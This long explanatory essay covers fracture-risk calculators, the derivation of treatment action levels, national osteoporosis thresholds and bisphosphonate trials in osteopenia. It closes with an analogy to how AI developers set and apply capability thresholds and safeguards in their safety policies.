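Doctors can also use other calculators. The Garvan calculator, from Australia, has fewer inputs than FRAX but includes the number of falls in the past year and the number of earlier fractures. It does not adjust for ethnicity, which Reid and Bolland think effectively limits it to white populations. QFracture can draw on patients' health records for a longer list of risk factors.

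The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, accepts both FRAX and QFracture. Its January 2026 draft guideline, *Osteoporosis*, lists some differences between them. FRAX records only whether a person drinks more than three units of alcohol a day, while QFracture has several levels. QFracture also accounts for hormone replacement therapy, and it accepts patients from age 30, compared with 40 for FRAX. NICE's committee found no evidence that either tool was better, but it told doctors to use the same one throughout a patient's care.

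Garvan differs from FRAX most in old age because it does not adjust for the chance of dying before having a fracture. In the simplified example, the woman with a 10% hazard of death had a 12% probability of fracture with this adjustment and would have an 18% probability without it. If the action level were 15%, she would qualify for treatment only without the adjustment, so a level that suits one calculator may be wrong for the other.

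FRAX's method better forecasts whether she will have a fracture, but it can understate the case for treating her. If she dies after four years, her treatment also ends then, so it costs less. While she is alive, each year of treatment prevents as many fractures as it would in a healthier woman with the same fracture hazard. Reid and Bolland add that drugs achieve substantial benefits within three to five years. They worry that a ten-year probability that allows for death hides those benefits and leads doctors to undertreat older people at high risk.

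### Deriving the action level

Once a doctor has a probability, the decision depends on four quantities:

- p is the person's risk of a fracture without treatment.
- r is the relative risk reduction, the share of those fractures that treatment prevents.
- H is the loss from one fracture.
- C is the cost of treatment, including its side effects and inconvenience.

The risk, the reduction and the cost must all refer to the same course of treatment and the same period, and H and C must be in the same units. On average, treating one person prevents p × r fractures and so avoids a loss of p × r × H. Treatment is worthwhile when

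p × r × H > C

Dividing both sides by r × H gives the action level, p*:

p* = C ÷ (r × H)

The number needed to treat, meaning how many people must have the treatment to prevent one fracture, comes from the same quantities:

number needed to treat = 1 ÷ (p × r)

If a drug prevents 40% of fractures, doctors must treat 83 people with a 3% risk to prevent one fracture, but only 25 people with a 10% risk. Whether 83 is too many depends on how bad a fracture is compared with the treatment. The inequality is equivalent to requiring that the number needed to treat be smaller than H ÷ C. If one fracture does as much damage as 100 courses of treatment, treating 83 people to prevent one is worthwhile.

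Two people with the same risk can need different decisions because the other quantities also vary. The University of Washington page gives the example of a rodeo rider, who has a high risk of fracture that Fosamax will not reduce. In the formula, p is high but r is close to zero. The page also recommends a drug for the healthy 67-year-old with a 4.6% risk of hip fracture, but for the thin smoker with a 4.7% risk it recommends quitting smoking and eating more, which would address the causes of her risk and benefit her health in other ways.

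The formula also applies to other risks. For example, H could be the loss from a cyberattack and C the cost of a safeguard, although those numbers would be much harder to find.

### Where 3% and 20% came from

The American treatment threshold of 3% for hip fractures, which doctors use alongside the 20% threshold for major fractures, comes from a 2008 analysis led by Anna Tosteson, who had attended the WHO meeting in Rome. Her team found that treatment became cost-effective at a risk of about 3%. At the time, a year's supply of an oral bisphosphonate, a drug that slows the breakdown of bone, typically cost about $600. Alendronate, the active ingredient of Fosamax, is a bisphosphonate.

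According to the University of Washington page, the analysis is optimistic about the drugs' effectiveness and long-term safety. Both assumptions lower the action level, because overstating r inflates the denominator and understating C shrinks the numerator.

The price assumption went out of date almost immediately. *Impact of Generic Alendronate Cost on the Cost-Effectiveness of Osteoporosis Screening* explains that cheap generic alendronate reached the US market in 2008 and its price later fell to about $84 a year at discount pharmacies. Most published analyses had assumed the older prices.

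A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a five-year course prevents 40% of hip fractures over ten years, and count only the price of the drug. At $600 a year the course costs $3,000, and an action level of 3% implies that avoiding one hip fracture is worth $250,000 ($3,000 ÷ (0.03 × 0.4)). Keeping that value fixed and changing the price gives these levels:

| Price of the drug | Action level, counting only the drug | Action level with $1,000 of other costs |
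|---|---|---|
| $600 a year for five years | 3% | 4% |
| $84 a year for five years | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| $50,000 for one year | 50% | 51% |

The last row uses the highest price Reid and Bolland give for anabolic drugs, which build new bone. These drugs may prevent more than 40% of some fractures, so the true level could be lower, but it would still be far above the level for a cheap tablet. Reid and Bolland conclude that the American levels are no longer valid and that no single level can suit every drug.

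The other $1,000 represents appointments, scans, side effects and the nuisance of taking tablets. It hardly affects the action level when the drug is expensive, but more than triples it when the drug costs $84 a year. These other costs are harder to price than the drug, and patients may weigh them differently.

### A level that was too low to use

An action level based on cost-effectiveness falls as the drug gets cheaper. In Britain, oral bisphosphonates were so cheap by 2017 that NICE calculated they were cost-effective for anyone with a ten-year fracture risk of at least 1%, which covers almost every woman past the menopause. If the drug prevents 40% of fractures, doctors would have to treat 250 women at 1% risk to prevent one fracture.

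Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported the 1% figure alongside NOGG's much higher levels and NICE's caution that not every patient at low risk should get a drug. But *State of the art in osteoporosis risk assessment and treatment* says some bodies that pay for treatment at first took 1% as the level at which doctors should prescribe. NICE had calculated it as the risk at which treatment would be value for money for the health service. That calculation didn't cover whether a patient at 1% would want to take tablets for years, which Reid and Bolland think should depend on safety and the patient's own motivation.

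Estimates also depend on how much a health system will pay for a gain in health. Economists often measure such gains in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. *Role of Bisphosphonate Therapy in Patients with Osteopenia* cites an analysis by Schousboe and colleagues of alendronate for women aged 55 to 75 with T-scores between −1.5 and −2.4 and no earlier fracture. Treatment cost between $70,000 and $332,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained, which was too much to be worthwhile. A 2016 analysis of similar women in Korea concluded that drug treatment could be cost-effective even if the health system would pay no more than about $25,700 per quality-adjusted life year.

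For women over 65, Reid and Bolland suggest treating with generic bisphosphonates at a major fracture risk of 10% to 15%. They draw partly on a model that used health records from Manitoba, in Canada:

| Action level for major fractures | Women over 65 who qualify | Share of women with major fractures who qualify | Share of women with hip fractures who qualify | Number needed to treat for five years |
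|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 83% | 92% | 34 |
| 15% | 33% | 59% | 74% | 22 |

Lowering the treatment threshold from 15% to 10% nearly doubles the number of women on treatment. The number needed to treat of 34 is also an average over everyone above 10%, including women at very high risk, so it must be higher for a woman who only just qualifies.

### Levels that rise with age

Tosteson's 3% threshold is the same for all ages. In a separate analysis, which the University of Washington page also reports, Kanis found that the hip fracture risk at which treatment becomes cost-effective ranged from 1.1% at age 50 to 9% at age 85.

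One reason for such a rise is that a treatment level based on hip fracture risk also stands in for the risk of other fractures. In NOGG's figures, a woman at the treatment level has a major fracture risk eight times her hip fracture risk at age 50, but less than four times at 70. A 50-year-old with a 1.1% risk of breaking her hip therefore also has a considerable risk of other fractures, while hip fractures make up more of an older woman's total risk.

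NOGG set its own levels in a different way. Up to the age of 70, a person qualifies if their risk is at least that of a woman of the same age who has already had a fracture. British doctors already treated such women, so it made sense to treat others with the same risk. NOGG then checked that treatment at these levels was cost-effective. From 70 onwards the levels stay fixed:

| Age | UK level, major fracture | US level, major fracture | UK level, hip fracture | US level, hip fracture |
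|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3% | 20% | 0.91% | 3% |
| 55 | 9.5% | 20% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 60 | 12.2% | 20% | 2.3% | 3% |
| 65 | 16.5% | 20% | 3.5% | 3% |
| 70 and over | 20.3% | 20% | 5.4% | 3% |

At 50, a woman can qualify for treatment in Britain with about a third of the fracture risk she would need in the United States. At 70, the two countries' treatment thresholds for major fractures are almost the same, but the British threshold for hip fractures is nearly twice the American one. The University of Washington page cites a study in which the American thresholds would lead doctors to treat almost all white women over 75. Under NOGG's rule, the share of women who could qualify rises with age from about 30% to 50%.

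The action-level formula doesn't by itself justify raising the threshold with age, as NOGG does. A 50-year-old with an 8% risk of a major fracture qualifies for treatment, while a 65-year-old with a 16% risk does not, even though treatment would prevent about twice as many fractures in women like her. Hip fractures, which are among the most serious, also make up a larger share of the older woman's risk. The rule makes sense as a way to share treatment between age groups when the drug is cheap enough to be cost-effective for all of them. It makes treatment available to younger women at unusually high risk for their age, most of whom would not reach a fixed 20% threshold.

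NOGG also has a procedure for deciding who needs a scan. A doctor first runs FRAX without bone density. At age 60, a person with a major fracture risk below 6.0% gets advice on diet and exercise, and a person above 14.6% can start treatment. Anyone in between has a scan, and the doctor runs FRAX again with the result. Treatment then depends on whether the new probability is above 12.2%. This reserves scans for the people whose treatment is most likely to depend on the result.

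### The new English guideline

NICE took a simpler approach in the guideline it published on 29 July 2026. The Royal Osteoporosis Society's *NICE updates osteoporosis guidelines* (2026) reports that a single threshold for scans replaces the earlier age-based approach. According to Guideline Central (2026), doctors should consider a scan for people whose ten-year risk of a major fracture is 10% or more, and NICE expects to issue its recommendations on drug choice in June 2027.

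According to the January draft, the committee chose a level of 10% because its members thought that 5% would send too many people for scans and 20% would miss chances to prevent fractures. They also noted that few people in drug trials had a risk below 10%, so the benefit of treatment at lower risks was uncertain. They preferred a single figure because doctors who are not bone specialists would find it easier to use. The committee set the level by consensus and did not use a formula to calculate it.

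NICE's draft gave the T-score more influence over treatment than NOGG does. NOGG feeds the scan result back into FRAX and compares the new probability with its treatment threshold, whereas the draft used FRAX mainly to decide who should have a scan. The committee decided that predicted risk alone should not determine treatment. Among people who met the conditions for a scan, doctors were to consider a drug for anyone with an earlier hip or spine fracture or a T-score of −2.5 or lower. A score of −1.5 or lower was enough for people with another risk factor, such as any fragility fracture or frequent glucocorticoid use, and −1 or lower was enough for people over 65 on high doses of glucocorticoids.

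### The mixed American rule

US guidance gives doctors three reasons to treat: a T-score of −2.5 or lower, osteopenia with a high FRAX result, or an earlier fracture of the hip or spine. Reid and Bolland say that most current reasons for prescribing these drugs come from clinical judgement, with little quantitative analysis.

The three routes can lead to very different numbers needed to treat. Suppose again that a drug prevents 40% of fractures. Doctors would have to treat about 13 women with osteopenia and a 20% risk of a major fracture to prevent one such fracture. The number is 89 for women like the 50-year-old South African, who would qualify on her T-score despite a risk of only 2.8%. A woman with a T-score of −2.4, a 15% risk of a major fracture and a 2% risk of a hip fracture would not qualify.

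Still, one reason to keep the T-score as a route to treatment is that much of the trial evidence comes from people with scores of −2.5 or lower, so doctors can be surest that the drugs work in them. A past hip or spine fracture is also quick to check and usually means a high risk anyway.

The mixed rule is awkward to explain to patients, because a doctor may have to tell a woman that she does not have osteoporosis but should take an osteoporosis drug. Reid and Bolland think this is probably a large part of why so few people take the drugs. They would diagnose osteoporosis when a patient's calculated risk of fracture reaches a threshold in line with local prescribing. They also report that WHO is reconsidering its support for a definition based on bone density.

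## Checking in trials who benefits from treatment

To use the action-level formula, doctors need a figure for r, the share of fractures that treatment prevents, which they get from randomised trials. Researchers assign people by chance to a drug or a placebo, so a large difference in fractures between the two groups is probably due to the drug. For osteopenia, doctors need trials to show whether the drug works in people whose bone density is only moderately low, whether a programme that selects people by estimated risk prevents fractures, and whether the drug does more good than harm when the risk is low.

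### Alendronate above and below the cutoff

Some of the strongest evidence against treating osteopenia comes from a trial that Merck paid for. *Effect of Alendronate on Risk of Fracture in Women* (Cummings, Black and colleagues, 1998) describes the part of the Fracture Intervention Trial in which 4,432 women aged 54 to 81 took alendronate or a placebo for about four years. At the start, all had low bone density at the hip and none had a spinal fracture.

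The trial included more women with osteopenia than its designers had planned. They meant to enrol women with T-scores of −2 or lower, calculated from the scanner manufacturer's figures for young adults. A national survey later showed that their cutoff corresponded to a T-score of −1.6, so about a third of the women had denser bones than intended.

Over the whole trial, 14.1% of the placebo group and 12.3% of the alendronate group had a fracture that a doctor diagnosed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results varied a great deal with bone density:

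| T-score at the hip | Diagnosed fracture, placebo | Diagnosed fracture, alendronate | Number needed to treat | Spinal fracture on X-ray, placebo | Spinal fracture on X-ray, alendronate | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 or lower | 19.6% | 13.1% | 15 | 5.8% | 2.9% | 35 |
| −2.5 to −2.0 | 12.3% | 12.7% | None prevented | 3.6% | 1.9% | 59 |
| −2.0 to −1.6 | 9.5% | 10.9% | None prevented | 1.5% | 1.3% | 363 |

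If alendronate prevented the same share of diagnosed fractures at every density, chance would produce a pattern this strong only about once in 100 trials. Yet the drug raised hip bone density by almost the same amount in all three groups, between 4.6% and 4.8% compared with the placebo. In the women with osteopenia, this increase did not reduce diagnosed fractures, and Cummings and colleagues could not explain why.

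They also warned that they had not designed the trial to find a threshold. When they grouped the women by the density of the whole hip instead of the femoral neck, the drug's benefit seemed to extend to a T-score of −2. Still, the result is unlikely to reflect bias in the sponsor's favour, because it gave doctors a reason not to prescribe Fosamax for osteopenia.

### Zoledronate in older women with osteopenia

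Other trials were more encouraging. Pooled results for risedronate, another bisphosphonate, suggested that it prevented fractures in people with osteopenia, and clodronate reduced fractures among women over 75 enrolled regardless of bone density. But the American College of Physicians considered the evidence of benefit limited for women 65 or older with osteopenia.

*Fracture Prevention with Zoledronate* (Reid, 2018) tested a stronger treatment in this group. The trial enrolled 2,000 women in Auckland who were 65 or older and had a T-score between −1 and −2.5 at the hip. Their average age was 71. Half received zoledronate, a bisphosphonate given into a vein, and half received salt water. Each woman was due four infusions, 18 months apart, and the researchers followed her for six years. A public research council paid for the trial, and Novartis supplied the drug.

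In the placebo group, 190 women had a fragility fracture, compared with 122 in the zoledronate group. Zoledronate spared one woman a fracture for every 15 treated, the same number that Cummings and colleagues found for alendronate in women with osteoporosis. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because 11.5% of the placebo group started taking a bisphosphonate during the trial.

Reid then checked whether women at high risk accounted for the result. Leaving out the 163 women who had a T-score below −2.5 at the hip or spine made no difference, and zoledronate still reduced the rate of first fractures by 37%. Without the 707 women whose risk was above the American treatment threshold for hip or major fractures, the reduction was 40%. The drug therefore worked about as well, in relative terms, in women whom the American rule would usually leave untreated.

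A rule based on estimated harm needs treatment to give a similar relative reduction at every level of risk, because the number of fractures prevented then rises in step with risk. In the alendronate trial, however, the relative reduction depended on the T-score. Zoledronate may also work somewhat better in thinner bones. *Intravenous zoledronate for postmenopausal women with osteopenia and osteoporosis*, a review of 12 trials, found that the drug reduced spinal fractures on X-ray by 70% over three years in women with osteoporosis, while the reduction in spinal fractures in Reid's trial was a little over half.

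### Why the numbers needed to treat disagree

People often quote a number needed to treat of more than 100 for osteopenia, and the 363 in the alendronate trial is one such figure. It looks irreconcilable with Reid's 15, but the two figures count different fractures. Each of Reid's groups had 1,000 women, and the last column here follows from the counts:

| Fracture counted | Women affected, placebo | Women affected, zoledronate | Number needed to treat for six years |
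|---|---|---|---|
| Any fragility fracture, including spinal fractures found only on X-ray | 190 | 122 | 15 |
| Any fracture with symptoms, including fingers and toes | 214 | 163 | 20 |
| Any spinal fracture | 49 | 23 | 38 |
| Hip fracture | 12 | 8 | 250 |

The figure of 363 counts only spinal fractures, so it should be compared with 38. Two causes of about equal size explain the remaining gap. First, 4.9% of women in Reid's placebo group had a new spinal fracture, about three times the 1.5% among women with T-scores of −2.0 to −1.6 in the alendronate trial. Second, zoledronate prevented about half of these fractures, while alendronate prevented 18%.

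The women in Reid's trial had an average T-score of −1.6 at the femoral neck, so their bones were no thinner than those of the women in the alendronate trial. But none was under 65, whereas a third of the women in the alendronate trial were. About 13% already had a spinal fracture, which the alendronate trial did not allow, and Reid followed the women for almost two years longer. A number needed to treat is therefore of little use without the patients' ages, the length of treatment and the types of fracture counted.

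The figure of 363 is also very imprecise, because it comes from 10 women with new spinal fractures on placebo and 8 on alendronate. One more fracture in the alendronate group would have more than doubled it. The data are consistent with anything from a two-thirds reduction in spinal fractures to a doubling.

The table's figure of 250 for hip fractures is no more reliable, because only 20 women in Reid's whole trial broke a hip. That is too few to show whether zoledronate prevents hip fractures in women with osteopenia.

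### Screening people by risk

A drug that works in a trial can prevent few fractures in practice, because doctors have to find the right people and persuade them to take it. Three large European trials tested this whole process by randomly assigning older women to screening or ordinary care. In all three, the women's own doctors ultimately decided whether to treat them.

SCOOP, in England, enrolled 12,483 women aged 70 to 85. Researchers calculated FRAX probabilities for the screening group from a questionnaire, and invited women whose hip fracture risk was high for their age for a scan. ROSE, in Denmark, randomised 34,229 women and offered scans to those with a major fracture risk of at least 15%. SALT, in the Netherlands, enrolled 11,032 women aged 65 to 90 who already had a risk factor, and its screening programme included a scan and a check for spinal fractures.

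SCOOP had the most striking result, a 28% reduction in hip fractures with screening. *Management of Patients With High Baseline Hip Fracture Risk by FRAX* reports 164 hip fractures over five years in the screening group and 218 in the control group. The effect was larger in women with a higher FRAX probability at the start, as expected if the programme was treating the people most likely to benefit. But screening had no detectable effect on fractures overall.

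The drugs can hardly explain all of SCOOP's result. Researchers recommended treatment to only 898 women, 14.4% of the screening group. Screening seemed to prevent 54 hip fractures. Assuming treatment prevents a third of hip fractures, it could account for all 54 only if those 898 women would otherwise have had about 160, three quarters of the number in the entire control group. Probably chance contributed, or screening led women to change something else, such as how they guarded against falls.

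*The Effect of a Screening and Treatment Program* reports that screening in SALT produced no statistically significant reduction in any type of fracture over an average of 3.7 years, although a quarter of the women in the screening group qualified for a drug. Hip fractures were 9% less frequent with screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Osteoporosis to Prevent Fractures* reports a pooled analysis of the three trials, in which screening reduced hip fractures by 17% and major osteoporotic fractures by 6%. About 5 fewer women per 1,000 had a hip fracture over roughly four to five years, so doctors would have to screen about 200 women to prevent one hip fracture.

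The pooled analysis covers 42,009 women, a total that is possible only if it counts the 18,605 Danish women in ROSE's narrower analysis rather than all 34,229. SCOOP also included only some of the women it invited, about a third according to *Is it time to consider population screening for fracture risk*, a position paper from the International Osteoporosis Foundation. The result therefore applies best to women who are willing to be screened.

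The task force concluded in January 2025 that the screening it recommends for women has a moderate net benefit, but found too little evidence to make a recommendation for men. It does not consider cost. The *2024 Royal Australian College of General Practitioners and Healthy Bones Australia guideline* is more cautious about the same three trials. It calls the hip fracture result promising, but says the evidence does not yet support a national screening programme, partly because nobody has worked out the best risk thresholds for Australia.

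None of these trials tested treatment based on FRAX alone. The task force found no published study designed to test this, and nearly all trials of bone drugs used scans to decide who could enrol. Most of the 21 trials comparing bisphosphonates with a placebo had a T-score criterion, although only six required a score in the osteoporotic range.

This gap would matter less if drugs prevented the same share of fractures whatever the cause of a person's risk, but they may not. *Preventing Hip (Proximal Femoral) Fractures* describes a trial in which women in their seventies with very low bone density had fewer hip fractures on risedronate. The benefit was much less clear in women of 80 or older, most of whom qualified for the trial because of other risk factors, such as a tendency to fall, which a bone drug can't change.

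### Side effects at low risk

Bisphosphonates have two rare but serious side effects. One is an atypical femoral fracture, a break in the shaft of the thigh bone after little or no force. The other is osteonecrosis of the jaw, in which part of the jawbone dies.

The task force cites a study in which new users of bisphosphonates had a 53% higher rate of atypical thigh fractures than non-users over an average of one year. In another study, the rate among new users of zoledronate was about two and a half times the rate among non-users. Both figures are relative risks of a rare event. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between users and non-users may explain some of the increase.

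No woman in Reid's trial had either problem, but a side effect that occurs in none of 1,000 people could still have a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. The apparent reduction in hip fractures was only 4 in 1,000. Reid acknowledged that the trial was too small to be conclusive about such rare events.

The task force gives estimates of 1 to 6 cases of the jaw problem per 10,000 users. In its pooled drug trials, treatment prevented about 30 hip fractures and 180 spinal fractures per 10,000 people, a far larger benefit. But the drug prevents fewer fractures in people at lower risk, and there is no obvious reason for the jaw problem to be rarer in them too. In people with a tenth of the fracture risk, the drug would prevent about 3 hip fractures and 18 spinal fractures per 10,000, with the same 1 to 6 jaw cases. Someone at low enough risk would be better off without the drug, even if it were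 free.

Milder side effects are more common. In Reid's trial, 56 women on zoledronate and 5 on placebo refused a second infusion because of a reaction to the first, usually a few days of fever and aches. Another 6 on zoledronate stopped because of inflammation in the eye. In the trial by Cummings and colleagues, 47% of women had stomach or gullet complaints in both the alendronate and placebo groups, despite the tablets' reputation for upsetting the stomach. However, the researchers had excluded women with serious stomach trouble and taught the rest to take the tablets properly.

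### The overdiagnosis dispute

Critics think it was a mistake for bone medicine to begin treating people who had not broken a bone. In *Overdiagnosis of bone fragility in the quest to prevent hip fracture* (2015), Järvinen, Michaëlsson and colleagues argued that risk calculators had made the problem worse by at least doubling the number of candidates for drugs. Under American guidelines, about 75% of white women over 65 qualified. They calculated that doctors had to treat 175 women for about three years to prevent one hip fracture. They also said that frail old people break their hips mainly because they fall, and that few trials had included anyone over 80. Medical Xpress' *Drug treatment to prevent hip fracture is neither viable nor cost effective* (2015) quotes their conclusion that the drugs achieve "at best a marginal reduction in hip fractures".

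Compston (2015), in *Overdiagnosis of osteoporosis*, called this biased and misleading. Compston chaired NOGG, the group behind the British treatment levels, so she was defending an approach she had helped create. She objected that the figure of 175 combined women who had already had a fracture with women who had not, which made it too high for the first group. It also counted only hip fractures, although most fragility fractures in older people occur elsewhere.

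Her second objection is stronger than her first for osteopenia. Based on the task force's pooled drug trials, doctors must treat about 330 people to prevent one hip fracture, which is even worse than the critics' figure, but only about 55 to prevent one spinal fracture. Järvinen and colleagues were right that few people avoid a broken hip by taking these drugs, but the drugs also prevent other fractures.

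Compston replied that bone strength affects whether a fall breaks a bone, and that most studies of fall prevention programmes in older people had not shown fewer fractures. She also noted that trials with too few people over 80 can't show that treatment fails at that age. In pooled trials of 1,392 women aged 80 or older with osteoporosis, risedronate reduced new spinal fractures by 81% within a year. That is good evidence for treating very old women with thin bones, but it doesn't cover those whose risk comes mainly from falling.

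In its *Statement in response to recent BMJ paper by Jarvinen et al*, the European Calcified Tissue Society complained that the critics had overlooked a reduction in deaths of about 30% among people treated after a hip fracture. This is a reason to treat people who have broken a hip, but it has little bearing on whether to treat a woman with osteopenia and no fractures.

The critics also said that being told one is at risk is a psychological burden. SCOOP found no difference in anxiety between the women it screened and the other participants. But all of them had volunteered, and women who dread such news may have declined the invitation.

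### An infusion every five or ten years

When Reid's results came out in 2018, the bone specialist Clifford Rosen wrote an editorial urging doctors to consider age and earlier fractures as well as bone density. According to AJMC's *Six-Year Study of Zoledronate for Osteopenia Shows Reduction in Fragility Fractures*, Rosen also warned against applying the results to women aged 50 to 64. A trial in women covering most of that age range was already under way in Auckland.

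Bolland (2025) reported the results for 1,054 women aged 50 to 60. Their T-scores were between 0 and −2.5, with averages of about −0.5 at the hip and spine, so many of them did not even have osteopenia. One group received zoledronate at the start and again after five years, another received it only at the start, and the third received placebo infusions. Over ten years the fractures were as follows:

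| Outcome | Two infusions | One infusion | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spinal fracture on X-ray | 6.3% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| Major osteoporotic fracture | 11.6% | 14.0% | 19.7% |
| Any fracture | 24.7% | 27.4% | 35.3% |

For spinal fractures, the main outcome, the number needed to treat was 21 with two infusions and 22 with one. The evidence for one infusion is weaker because its effect on spinal fractures just missed statistical significance after adjustment for testing two regimens. Nobody had an atypical thigh fracture or osteonecrosis of the jaw. Nine of the 703 women who received zoledronate had eye inflammation after the first infusion.

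These women counted as low risk. The Garvan calculator estimated their average chance of a fragility fracture over ten years at about 9%, but 28% of the placebo group had one. The trial used a broad definition that included spinal fractures found only on X-ray, many of which a doctor would never have diagnosed. Such fractures matter less to a patient than a broken hip, though Cummings and colleagues note that they can cause pain and make later fractures more likely.

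In January 2025, AAFP, the American family doctors' academy, put the price of zoledronate at $40 to $500 a dose. Treating 21 women with two doses each, to spare one of them a spinal fracture, costs about $1,700 to $21,000 for the drug, plus the cost of the infusions. Daily tablets or a more expensive drug could easily be overtreatment for the same women. The low price and the long gap between doses reduce C in the action-level formula, so they can justify treating many more people, including some with normal bone density. The trials therefore don't support a general claim that doctors overtreat osteopenia.

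Few doctors are likely to act on the trial's results soon. Brett, a primary care doctor in Colorado, wrote that the trial would not affect practice for now, because doctors do not usually screen women under 65 without risk factors or treat women with normal bone density. The results also come from a single trial, mostly of women of European descent.

A patient would also have to wait for the benefit. In *Antifracture Efficacy of 5- or 10-Yearly Zoledronate in Women*, Bolland, Nisa and colleagues (2025) found no reduction in spinal fractures during the first five years, but a reduction of nearly 60% during the next five, which a shorter trial could have missed. The four-year alendronate trial may likewise have been too short to show a benefit in osteopenia, though this is hard to check because the drugs differ.

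The relative benefit was also about the same whatever a woman's bone density or estimated risk at the start. Bolland and colleagues suggest that a low-risk woman who wants the infusion might not need a scan first, since the result would not change how well the drug works. But they also point out that a scan is needed to identify women in their fifties with well above average density, whose lifetime risk of fracture is so low that treating them would probably not be worth the money.

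## Setting capability thresholds for AI models

In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards each time its models passed a certain level of ability. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail (Anthropic 2026). When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that it had left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need (Anthropic 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

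A later version of the policy, from 2025, allowed Anthropic to release a model if it was far enough below every threshold, or if it had passed one and the company had already applied the ASL-3 safeguards and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. This was close to a pure score rule, like giving a drug to everyone with a T-score of −2.5 or lower. To apply it, Anthropic had to know whether a model had passed a threshold.

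### How developers word their thresholds

A threshold has to specify what the model can do, who is using it, and what they could do without it. One of the most detailed examples is the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It applies to a model that could replace one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whose skills a weapons team would otherwise need. The imagined users are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

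The fixed date matters for the same reason that bone specialists compare every patient with young adults. If Anthropic compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model seeming to cross the threshold.

Developers differ most over cyberattacks. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025:

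| Developer and level | Cyber threshold | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | What the model can do |
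| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm |
| Anthropic | None | |

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Suppose a model can automate attacks on well-defended companies, but so can several tools that criminals already use. The model would meet OpenAI's threshold on ability alone. Google DeepMind would have to work out how much harm the model added, and the wording of its threshold gives no figure for "severe".

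In its 2025 policy, Anthropic drafted a cyber threshold for models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but acknowledged that neither the exact threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. It dropped the category in the February 2026 rewrite and did not restore it in version 3.4.

Not every developer has capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined 12 published safety policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development.

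### Training compute as a cruder score

Some laws use a simpler measure, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26.

A regulator can check a training compute threshold without running any tests, and a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If efficiency triples each year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, after three years a developer needs only one twenty-seventh of the compute to reach the same capability. A fixed threshold would miss the newer model even if the original had been well above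 it.

Compute is more useful for deciding when to test. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts efficiency gains as well as extra calculations) or after six months of improvements to a trained model. A fourfold increase justified new tests because the old results might be out of date, even if the increase wasn't dangerous in itself.

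### Safeguards applied before anyone was sure

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards against biological and chemical weapons without being sure that its new model had crossed the threshold. That August, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies followed a stricter rule than the one they had written. Their thresholds described models that had a dangerous ability, but the companies acted because they couldn't rule that ability out. Under the action-level formula, a modest chance that a model is dangerous is enough to justify a safeguard that imposes little burden and protects against severe harm.

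Anthropic had already moved partway towards this rule. In its October 2024 policy, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of each threshold. It had found that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

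By February 2026 Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, since a model can answer questions about biology without being much help to someone working in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out whether the risk was high. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

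The difficulty is more like a bone scanner's accuracy error than its precision error. Repeating the same quiz gives a more precise score but doesn't show whether the quiz measures the right thing. British doctors send people with intermediate FRAX results for a bone scan, which takes minutes. Anthropic's equivalent of the scan took longer than its development of new models.

Later models have not made the judgement much easier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks issued with its release that September, concludes that the model crosses the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. The company held that view "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos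 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had been using since Fable 5. Under its policy, Anthropic plans a similar expansion of safeguards, to cover a wider range of uses, for models that do cross the novel-weapons threshold.

The next model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some results from its system card. Teams used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. On the first problem, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 thought so on the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility,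 and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

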